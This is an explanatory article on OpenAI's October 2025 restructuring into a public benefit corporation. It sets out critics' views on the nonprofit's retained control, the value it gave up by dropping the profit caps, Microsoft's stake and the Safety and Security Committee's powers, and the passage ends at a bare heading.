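# What Zvi Mowshowitz, Garrison Lovely, Tyler Whitmer and the LessWrong community say about OpenAI's restructuring

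## What did OpenAI's nonprofit control, and how did the October 2025 deal come about?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Investors in the PBC can earn unlimited profits. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26 percent of the shares, along with the right to appoint the PBC's directors. OpenAI's web page *Our structure* maintains that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the business. Some writers and lawyers close to the AI safety community doubt that the nonprofit has much real control, though their reasons differ.

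Zvi Mowshowitz writes an AI blog widely read by people who worry about the technology's risks. He criticizes the amount of money the nonprofit gave up more harshly than the others do. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, covered the restructuring for a year in his newsletter Obsolete and obtained several documents related to it. Tyler Whitmer was a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel before founding the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. He co-wrote Not For Private Gain, a series of open letters and reports to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Much of the debate over their work takes place on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users have long been interested in AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where Lovely reposts his articles in full.

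Lovely had indirect ties to two of the people who wrote the first letter. In Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, he disclosed that the Omidyar Network, where he was a reporter in residence, funds Encode AI, whose political director co-wrote the letter. He had also consulted for Longview Philanthropy, which had previously employed the letter's lead author, Page Hedley.

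### A charity that ran a company

OpenAI's founders did not want Google, or any other company answerable to shareholders, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its charitable mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2024) reported $137 million in cash donations, far less than the roughly $10 billion it thought in 2019 it would need. Most of the difference was the cost of computing power, and GPT-3 used over 17,000 times as much of it as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general.

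In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary and sold stakes in it with capped returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also wholly owned the small company that managed the subsidiary, so its board could intervene in any business decision, including whether to release a model. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit would govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

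Not for Private Gain (2025), the first letter in the series, draws these terms from OpenAI's announcements and from chief executive Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. The operating agreement was not public, so the critics compared the new structure with OpenAI's own summary of the old one.

Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission alone and could in principle have decided that the business should never make money. Enforcement is also weaker for a PBC, because only shareholders can sue it for neglecting its public benefit. Whitmer told Robert Wiblin (2025), in *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, that he knew of no reported case of a shareholder winning such a suit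 since Delaware passed its PBC statute more than a decade ago.

Charities have no shareholders, so state attorneys general police them and can go to court if directors betray the charitable purpose. OpenAI answered to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates and holds its assets. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete that California requires notice of a major transaction but sets no deadline for its attorney general to decide. That was a serious problem for OpenAI, whose investors had set deadlines.

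### From the firing of Altman to the reversal of May 2025

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all the employees signed a letter backing him, Microsoft took his side, and within days he was chief executive again, with a new board being formed. OpenAI's lawyers later described this as a wave of genuine support, after which the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever". A former employee who had signed the letter told Obsolete that staff were selling shares at the time and had millions of dollars at stake. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI had already drifted from its commitments despite its structure. The board clearly had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him from returning, which bears on every later argument about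 the nonprofit's "control".

By Lovely's account, investors then began pressing OpenAI to shed its nonprofit control. Those who contributed to the $6.6 billion it raised in October 2024 could demand their money back if it did not restructure within two years. OpenAI also stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion round the following spring if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, told Fortune (2024) that the nonprofit would "continue to exist and thrive" and receive full value for its stake.

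OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. In effect, the nonprofit would become a grantmaker with a large block of shares.

Hedley, Whitmer and their co-authors sent the first Not For Private Gain letter on 17 April 2025. More than 30 people signed it, including former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Earlier that month, a coalition of California nonprofits had petitioned the state's attorney general for a proper valuation of the charity's assets. Not For Private Gain argued instead that if the mission is to make AGI go well, no sum of money could serve it better than control of a leading AI company. It compared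 the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943. OpenAI told Fortune that its nonprofit would be "strengthened".

On 5 May OpenAI changed course, and Taylor announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The business would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit. OpenAI would drop the profit caps and have what Altman called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

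### What the critics made of the reversal

The press mostly reported that OpenAI had backed down. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said the nonprofit board remained "the ultimate boss", but added that Altman now had much tighter control over that board. Some readers close to the safety community were more generous to Altman. One commenter on Mowshowitz's blog quoted the blog Astral Codex Ten, which credited Altman with designing a structure good enough to defeat his own later attempt to escape it.

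Mowshowitz was less impressed in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*. He called the new structure "not ideal but ultimately acceptable" if the nonprofit's control worked in practice, its shares matched the value of the profits it was giving up, and it spent the money on the original mission. He expected OpenAI to fall short on all three, and judged the control "at best weakened, and potentially fake". He did value the nonprofit's ability to shield Altman from investors if he ever wanted to forgo profit for safety. But he did not expect the board to restrain Altman from putting profit ahead of safety.

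Whitmer objected to the PBC itself. He told Wiblin that the nonprofit had until then had its "hand on the lever", but that as the controlling shareholder of a PBC it would only choose the people who made the decisions. If the directors decided to release a dangerous model, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would have the same duty to weigh profit against the mission and might feel bound to make the same decision. Not for Private Gain (2025), the follow-up letter of May, explains that the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, so they can't make it do anything it no longer has the power to do. Whitmer and his co-authors called the new plan "identical in most respects" to the old one.

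When the authors made that claim, OpenAI had published few details, and they assumed a standard PBC with no special terms. As a fix, they proposed writing the priority of the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Whitmer, who told Wiblin that he is not a corporate lawyer, was unsure how far Delaware's balancing rule would allow this. The October deal adopted a version of the proposal for decisions about safety and security, so the outcome differed somewhat from the default he warned of.

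Lovely's main contribution was to publish, on 17 May, the 13-page letter that OpenAI's lawyers had sent to California's attorney general two days before. He wrote in his headline that OpenAI had "admitted" its nonprofit board would lose power, referring to a passage in which the lawyers concede that PBC directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. "Admitted" is a little strong, since Taylor had said much the same in public on 5 May. The real news was the lawyers' confirmation that the nonprofit could remove PBC directors "at any time, for any reason", which Bloomberg had reported as unsettled, and their statement that the nonprofit would have "access" to the PBC's technology. Lovely took "access" to mean that the nonprofit would hold a licence and no longer own or control the technology.

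Lovely also quoted SoftBank's finance chief, who told investors after the reversal that "nothing has really changed". He took this as a sign that the retained control was hollow, but it may be weaker evidence than that. Wiblin, in a thread that Mowshowitz reprinted, noted that SoftBank's stated conditions were an end to the caps and shares in a PBC, and the new plan delivered both. SoftBank had never insisted on removing the nonprofit, so it had no reason to be upset that the nonprofit was staying.

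### Did OpenAI need the change to raise money?

OpenAI's case for restructuring rested on competition. Its lawyers said that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion, and that Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. If OpenAI could not keep up, they argued, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission or obligation to the public. They wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent rounds because OpenAI could not offer conventional equity, and that those who did invest had made restructuring a condition. In his 5 May statement, Altman also defended dropping the caps, writing that they had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many.

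Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, had rejected the fundraising argument in a statement accompanying the April letter. He wrote that a cap of 100 times the money invested "does not really constrain" fundraising, and that the true purpose of moving control to a for-profit was to override the duty to humanity. The size of the cap supports his first point, since someone who invested at OpenAI's $300 billion valuation that spring would not reach it until the company was worth about $30 trillion. But OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples for later investors, and it has not disclosed them, so the 100-fold cap may not have applied to the investors it was seeking in 2025.

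The fundraising record is also inconclusive. Obsolete put the total raised between October 2024 and April 2025 at over $46 billion, all of it under the old structure, and much of it from investors who could reclaim it if that structure survived. Lovely thought the lawyers' claim contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but a round can be oversubscribed even if many investors turned it down. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Zingales here, accepted that the old structure had made OpenAI "far less investable" and that ordinary shares might be a fair compromise.

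Mowshowitz did not accept the argument about many AGI projects. He wrote that a cap matters whenever a handful of companies each have real market power, and that under near-perfect competition, profits would be so thin that keeping the cap would cost investors nothing. Lovely similarly argued that investors would hardly fight to remove a limit they never expected to reach.

Even if the claims about reluctant investors are entirely true, they don't justify weakening the nonprofit's control over how the business is run. As the lawyers described it, investors objected to the kind of equity on offer, which is a reason to issue ordinary shares. The April letter had already observed that OpenAI never explained why simplifying its equity required giving up nonprofit control.

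### The deal of 28 October and Lovely's four predictions

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, subject to 20 conditions. Microsoft, which could also have blocked it, consented in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth about $135 billion. Musk's lawsuit was the only remaining obstacle. The Not for Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to the mission. Lovely saw a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. Mowshowitz emphasized the loss in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

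Lovely had made four predictions on the day of the May reversal, and in October he scored them in Obsolete.

| Prediction, May 2025 | What had happened by 28 October | Lovely's score |
|---|---|---|
| The profit caps will go, and everyone will hold stock with unlimited upside | The caps went | True |
| OpenAI will not have to repay $26.6 billion to investors, who will accept the end of the caps instead | SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion | True |
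| The company will compensate the nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars for the caps | The nonprofit received a stake worth about $130 billion | False |
| The nonprofit will spend most of the money on OpenAI services for nonprofits and governments that could make life difficult for the company | Too early to tell | To be determined |

He was probably too hard on himself over the third. As he said himself, the $130 billion exceeded his guess only because OpenAI's valuation had soared. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that the stake was still worth tens of billions at May's valuation. The commenter used the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, which was out of date by May, but the objection also holds at the correct valuation of $300 billion, which makes 26 percent worth $78 billion.

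The fourth prediction was about what the nonprofit would become. In September OpenAI had announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits, which looked to Lovely like the kind of spending he had in mind. The renamed foundation then began by committing $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without giving a date for paying it out.

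## How much money did the nonprofit give up?

Before October 2025 the nonprofit had a claim on all profits above the caps and control of the company, both of which an investor would have paid for. Mowshowitz discussed what they were worth in autumn 2024, in *The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?*, when The Information was reporting that the nonprofit would get "at least a 25% stake" in the new company. He returned to the question a year later, after the nonprofit had accepted 26 percent, and called the deal potentially the largest theft in history.

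### What the capped structure would have paid

*Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), a Money Stuff column by Bloomberg's Matt Levine, gives the most useful public account of the old profit split, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting. Early investors would take the first $194 million of profit. Microsoft, which had put in $13.75 billion, would take 75 percent of the next $17.3 billion, and early investors and employees would share the rest. After that, Microsoft would get 49 percent, employees 41 percent, other investors 8 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent, until the investors reached their caps. All further profit would go to the nonprofit.

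OpenAI had not published the caps, so Levine supposed for illustration that Microsoft could earn ten times its money, or $137.5 billion. Microsoft would have received $13 billion by the time OpenAI had made $17.5 billion in profit, and would need $124.5 billion more. At 49 cents per dollar of profit, that would take another $254 billion, so Microsoft would reach its cap once OpenAI had made about $272 billion in total. Levine added, "I have no idea what Microsoft's cap is." Mowshowitz and others have since used the $272 billion as an estimate of where the caps lay.

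The table below uses it in the same way. In this simplified arithmetic, investors and employees take the first $272 billion and the nonprofit takes the rest.

| OpenAI's lifetime profits | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26 percent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion | +$52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion | none |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | −$98 billion |
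| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | −$468 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion | −$3.43 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new deal if OpenAI becomes merely very successful, and much worse if it becomes the most profitable company ever. The crossover point depends heavily on Levine's guess. If Microsoft's cap was 20 times its investment, the nonprofit would have waited until profits passed $552 billion, and the new stake would be worth more at any profit up to about $746 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the $272 billion figure was too low even in 2024, but a higher figure weakens his case, because a higher cap leaves less for the nonprofit.

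The table also leaves out investors who joined after Levine wrote, future share sales that will dilute the 26 percent, and the warrant, which entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It compares only profits, although a large part of the difference between the old claim and the new stake is timing. OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash through 2029, so the old claim would have paid nothing for years. The nonprofit can sell its shares or borrow against them much sooner. Even Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition's September report to the attorneys general, counts this earlier access to money as a benefit of the restructuring.

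### What was control worth?

Buyers usually pay more per share for a whole company than for a small stake, because owning all of it lets them run it. In Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, Lovely put this control premium at 20 to 30 percent in a typical deal and up to 70 percent in some. He read Musk's early 2025 offer of about $100 billion as an attempt to set a minimum price for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI.

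Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit should have received 20 to 40 percent of the PBC for its control alone, according to Lovely in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Compensation for the profits above the caps would be additional. If he is right, the 26 percent stake roughly pays for the control and leaves little or nothing for the profits.

That range fits the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, better than it fits the final deal. Under that deal the nonprofit kept some control, so a fair price would cover only the control it lost. Mowshowitz considers the control rights the nonprofit kept reasonable on paper, and he left control out of his estimate of the size of the theft.

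Some lawyers doubted that anyone could price control of a company trying to build AGI. Michael Dorff, who directs an institute for business law at UCLA, told Lovely that if AGI was five years away, it might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money". Rose Chan Loui said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the nonprofit's position was "pretty hard to compensate" because its value came from its rarity. If they are right, the difficulty of pricing control is a better argument for keeping it than for asking for more shares. Not For Private Gain had used the difficulty to argue for keeping control in April 2025.

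### Was it the largest theft in history?

Mowshowitz wrote "potentially" because he thought the break-up of the Soviet Union might have involved a larger theft. He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, even if its new control rights were as strong as its old ones, and thought "a plausible case" could be made for over $500 billion. He left the full calculation to others. He started from Levine's $272 billion, reports that OpenAI hoped to go public at a valuation of $1 trillion, and his own view that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

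The size of the loss depends heavily on how uncertain OpenAI's earnings are. Suppose OpenAI was certain to earn $500 billion. On the simplified rule, the switch to 26 percent costs the nonprofit $98 billion. Now suppose OpenAI has a 10 percent chance of earning $5 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. The average is still $500 billion, and the new stake is still worth $130 billion on average. But the old claim is worth 10 percent of $4.73 trillion, or $473 billion, so the loss is $343 billion. The old claim was something like a stock option, which is worth more when the possible outcomes are more extreme.

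His larger figure, a loss of more than $500 billion, is harder to defend. When he first published the post, he believed that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share. It covered the whole company, and he later corrected the mistake and apologized, but he did not change his estimates of the theft. If the whole company was worth $500 billion and the nonprofit came away with $130 billion of it, the nonprofit lost at most $370 billion, even if everyone else's claims were worthless. A loss above $500 billion makes sense only if the company is valued at something like the hoped-for $1 trillion.

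Newer investors' shares reduce the maximum further. Aigazine, a news site that isn't an especially strong source, puts the stake of those who invested in 2024 and 2025 at 19 percent of the company, or about $95 billion. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors may have needed uncapped shares. If they keep those shares, the nonprofit can have lost at most about $275 billion. For the loss to reach his lower figure of $250 billion, the capped claims of Microsoft, the employees and the early backers would have to total less than $25 billion. They would be worth roughly that in the example with a 10 percent chance of $5 trillion, but far more in a more ordinary forecast. His $250 billion is therefore close to the top of the possible range at the October 2025 price.

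Mowshowitz might answer that the price was too low. In autumn 2024, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $150 billion, a LessWrong commenter complained that Mowshowitz was helping the company by saying publicly that it was worth far more. A year later, OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled, which supports his view.

Lovely made the case with a much higher value for OpenAI, $30.9 trillion. He based it on the work of Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, who has estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide, and used Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share. Under the old caps, Microsoft would get less than 1 percent of the $30.9 trillion and the nonprofit would get nearly all of it. With a 26 percent stake, the nonprofit would get about $8 trillion.

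Mowshowitz quoted this passage and called the calculation "deeply silly", partly because each extra dollar of profit matters less when there are already so many. He is right that nobody should value the company this way. Lovely had anticipated this objection and replied that OpenAI itself had encouraged such fantasies. Altman once said that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it was "for sure not okay" for one group of investors to have that. The caps existed for this scenario, however unlikely, and the nonprofit has now given up about three quarters of what it would have received in it.

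### Did Microsoft gain at the nonprofit's expense?

Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of the PBC, one point more than the nonprofit. OpenAI had announced that Microsoft previously held 32.5 percent, which Mowshowitz assumed was a share of what remained after the nonprofit's portion. Since the nonprofit was getting 26 percent, that would have given Microsoft 32.5 percent of the other 74 percent, or 24 percent. He suspected that Microsoft had insisted on owning more than the nonprofit and had received extra shares as a result.

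The announcement doesn't support the assumption. OpenAI gave the 32.5 percent as Microsoft's stake "excluding the impact of OpenAI's recent funding rounds", but did not say that the number excluded the nonprofit. New investors dilute every existing stake, which explains the drop to 27 percent fairly well. If the 2025 investors hold 15 percent, as Aigazine reported, then Microsoft's 32.5 percent becomes 27.6 percent. Removing the 2024 investors' 4 percent as well brings it to 26.3 percent, so the actual 27 percent lies between the two estimates.

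Microsoft may still have done very well. Levine guessed that its old claim was capped at $137.5 billion, which it would receive in full only after OpenAI had earned $272 billion. If he was close, Microsoft exchanged that claim for shares already worth about $135 billion, with no upper limit. Any profit it now makes above the old cap would previously have gone to the nonprofit.

Microsoft consented to the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. It gained longer rights to OpenAI's models, through 2032. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how good a trade this was without knowing the real cap.

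Levine had noticed a year earlier that in those negotiations OpenAI's bankers at Goldman Sachs, facing Microsoft's at Morgan Stanley, would want to argue that profits would be enormous. Microsoft's claim was capped, so the larger the profits, the smaller its share of them. Oddly, the same argument would have entitled the nonprofit to most of the company.

### A smaller share of a bigger company

OpenAI answers the complaint about money by saying that the nonprofit is now rich. Altman said it could become the best-resourced nonprofit in the world if OpenAI did well, and could now spend money relatively quickly. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic, and compared the new structure to those of Patagonia and Change.org. Mowshowitz granted that the nonprofit had plenty left, but thought this was irrelevant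 if it had been entitled to more. He noted that charitable causes receive all of Patagonia's profits, and that a nonprofit owns 100 percent of Change.org.

His readers raised a better objection. One wrote that unless OpenAI could become "a normal company", the whole company would be worth less than the nonprofit's 26 percent stake. Others on LessWrong argued that the $500 billion valuation already reflected the expected restructuring, and that the nonprofit had taken a smaller share of a more valuable company. This is a serious problem for any estimate that applies the old profit split to the new valuation, including those above.

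On the simplified rule, the nonprofit would break even if the restructuring nearly doubled OpenAI's lifetime profits, from $532 billion to $1 trillion. The old claim would have paid $260 billion on the smaller amount, which equals 26 percent of the larger one. An increase of that size is possible, given how much computing power OpenAI needs to buy. Breaking even is less plausible for the largest outcomes, where the nonprofit would have received almost everything under the old claim.

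Mowshowitz mainly replied that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without removing the caps on old ones. He argued that doing both gave Microsoft and other early investors "hundreds of billions in value in exchange for nothing". He also dismissed the danger of refunds, because people who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would be unlikely to ask for their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. But if the $500 billion valuation depended on the restructuring, it might have fallen without the restructuring, and refunds might have looked attractive.

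Levine's column supports the first part of the reply. He wrote that OpenAI could become a for-profit company and leave Microsoft's odd claim in place, but every future investor would then have to work out what that claim was worth before valuing the remaining shares. He thought it better to value the claim once and exchange it for ordinary stock. This is a good reason to convert the old claims, but it doesn't settle how many shares each side should get, which is Mowshowitz's complaint.

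A few commenters disliked the word "theft". One thought it would confuse people, since one part of OpenAI seemed to be stealing from another. Another commenter replied that a charity's money is much closer to public property. Legally, the nonprofit's board unanimously agreed to the exchange and told California's attorney general that it was fair. The board has not published a calculation that would let anyone check this.

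### The stake today and what the nonprofit has given away

The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 that the nonprofit had assets of about $167 billion, more than any other American charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reprints much of the article. The figure comes from a tax filing and is for 31 December 2025. The nonprofit had started that year with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares.

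Those rights appear to be the warrant, whose terms OpenAI had not disclosed when it announced the deal. Mowshowitz had expected little from it. At the filing's valuation, the warrant adds 19 percent to the value of the nonprofit's holding, so the stake and warrant together are worth about as much as a 31 percent stake alone. The Information reported that the warrant could give the nonprofit shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. That would offset only a small part of the $3.43 trillion loss in the table's last row, although a company worth $5 trillion has not necessarily earned $5 trillion in profit.

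By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion. The nonprofit has been slow to spend it. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain praised some of the hires, including the OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the nonprofit's work on AI resilience.

Commentators also disagree about how the nonprofit should spend its money. It first promised $25 billion to health and AI resilience. Mowshowitz thought the health part was worthwhile but "highly off mission". A LessWrong commenter answered that curing disease is one of the main ways AGI could benefit humanity. Another thought that companies would pay for AI-assisted medicine anyway because it will be profitable, whereas few other funders are ready to spend $25 billion on making AI safer. The last argument seems right, because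 a charity does the most good by funding work that nobody else will pay for.

Not For Private Gain warned in September that the nonprofit might pay for things the company would otherwise have bought itself, a concern similar to Lovely's prediction about money flowing back to OpenAI. Its example was RAISE US, an organization that helps American workers adapt to AI. The OpenAI nonprofit was a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their for-profit businesses.

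In 2025 the nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is about half a percent of a $200 billion stake. Private foundations must spend roughly 5 percent a year, but the OpenAI nonprofit is exempt because it is a public charity. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. At $1 billion a year, the first $25 billion would take 25 years to spend.

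## What control did the nonprofit keep on paper, and what did it lose?

The nonprofit has to control the PBC as well as give money away. Most of its powers over the PBC come from agreements with two attorneys general. The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) largely match California's. OpenAI wrote some of them into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that binds its directors.

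### Choosing and removing directors

The nonprofit's main power comes from its Class N stock, which nobody else holds. As long as it keeps these shares, it alone appoints the PBC's directors. The shares are separate from its 26 percent stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of a coalition critical of OpenAI, noted in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could therefore sell the whole stake and still choose the board.

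The nonprofit can remove directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders. Not for Private Gain's November 2025 update, which cites the certificate of incorporation, explains that shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Lovely and Mowshowitz both mistakenly reported that the nonprofit has the sole power to remove directors. The memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments.

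Whitmer discussed this clause that month on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He guessed that Microsoft had negotiated it, but thought it too hard to use to deserve a headline. The arithmetic supports him, because if the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a removal, the other side needs about nine in ten of the remaining shares, which it can't reach without Microsoft's 27 percent. Even if the removal succeeds, only the nonprofit can fill the empty seat. But the protection weakens as the nonprofit sells shares to pay for grants. If it sold its whole stake, it would still appoint the directors but would have no votes to block their removal.

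The nonprofit has no direct power over the chief executive, which Mowshowitz very much wanted it to have. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter and a weak source, summarizes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could once dismiss Altman. Dismissing him now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, and Schizer estimated that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to stay. Under the rule as the newsletter describes it, he would need three, because dismissal takes four of the six non-employee directors. Either way, a minority of the board can now keep him in his job.

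If the directors protected Altman, the nonprofit could replace them, but removing him would then take two steps where one used to be enough. In 2023, the old board lost its fight with him within days.

### What the PBC needs permission for

The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or corporate governance guidelines, sell its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create stock that can vote for directors, except for some ordinary shares. It cannot change its certificate or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. Mowshowitz, who says he is not a lawyer, thought these protections were about as strong as anyone could reasonably hope for.

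The powers the nonprofit kept protect its own position and the company's existence, but don't give it a say over the business. The PBC can set prices, lobby and choose its chief executive without the nonprofit's approval, whereas under the old structure the nonprofit could have intervened in any of these decisions.

The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N stock if it wants to. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted it to. The memorandum provides a partial safeguard, because the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to:

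- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- an amendment that materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The list doesn't name surrendering the stock, but it would be hard to argue that this was not a change of control. The notice counts only once it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But he has no veto, so if he objected, he would have to go to court.

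The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Delaware normally requires a PBC to report only to its shareholders, and only every other year. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Whitmer considers these meetings a minimum, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse more.

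A less noticed clause requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the research, models and staff time the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Whitmer pointed out that the nonprofit could use this clause to borrow the PBC's employees and computing power to check on the PBC.

### The mission-only rule and the Safety and Security Committee

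The certificate now puts the mission first on "safety and security issues", as Not For Private Gain had proposed in May 2025. On these issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that the concessions he obtained ensured that "safety will be prioritized".

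The nonprofit enforces the rule mainly through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is part of its own board, not the PBC's. The SSC can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. A contract must also give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, chairs the committee. He can't be a PBC director, but he can attend all PBC board meetings and receives everything the directors receive. When Whitmer gave his interview, the other members were Quora cofounder Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony president Nicole Seligman. All three also sat on the PBC's board.

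Outsiders can't tell exactly how far the committee's powers go. The memorandum refers to a resolution of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not for Private Gain asked for it a year later. Wiblin guessed that the committee could also stop OpenAI from training a model. The memorandum covers oversight of "model development", but the only thing it explicitly mentions halting is releases.

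Whitmer was more worried about whether the committee would use its powers. He thought leaving the work to four volunteers with other jobs would be a serious failure, and wanted them to have a dedicated staff. His coalition also pointed out that the warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises sharply, gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution. The committee's members cannot legally consider that incentive, but they will still know about it.

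### What counts as a safety issue?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quoted, warned that OpenAI might classify pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. OpenAI could then base most of its strategy on shareholders' interests. Aguilar and Bracy observed that the certificate does not define safety and security decisions. Whitmer thought one could argue that the SSC can define them itself, because the mission-only rule covers "all actions and decisions" of its members.

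Suppose a competitor launches an impressive model. OpenAI has its own model, which has met the company's risk thresholds. The safety team wants six more weeks to test whether it helps with cyberattacks, but the sales team wants to release it in two weeks.

On a broad reading, the release date is a safety issue, because moving it forward cuts four weeks of testing. The directors can't consider the customers OpenAI would lose by waiting, but they could still approve the early release if they believed that OpenAI was more careful than its competitor and that humanity would benefit if OpenAI stayed ahead. Whitmer rejects this kind of reasoning because he sees OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI is safe and benefits everyone, not building it first. The mission-only rule bars the directors from considering profit, but they could follow it under either view of the mission.

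If the mission-only rule is read narrowly, a model's release date is a commercial decision, and the only safety question is whether the model meets the thresholds. The directors can weigh lost sales against more testing and choose the earlier date. The SSC can still overrule them, because its power to halt a release does not depend on the thresholds. If it does, the mission-only rule also applies to the decision. For release dates, the narrow reading therefore does most of its harm when the SSC doesn't intervene.

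Mowshowitz's summary of the memorandum makes the rule look clearer than it is. He lists "competitive pressures" and "market timing" among the things the SSC may not consider, but neither phrase appears in the memorandum. The memorandum's phrase "any other interest" might cover both, though OpenAI could argue that keeping up with competitors is part of the mission.

The Midas Project's warning is more convincing for pricing and partnerships. The SSC's known powers concern how OpenAI develops and deploys models, so it would struggle to block a licensing deal on the ground that it was bad for humanity. Not for Private Gain gave lobbying as its example of a gap, since OpenAI could oppose a safety law for commercial reasons without breaking the rule.

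### The same people on both boards

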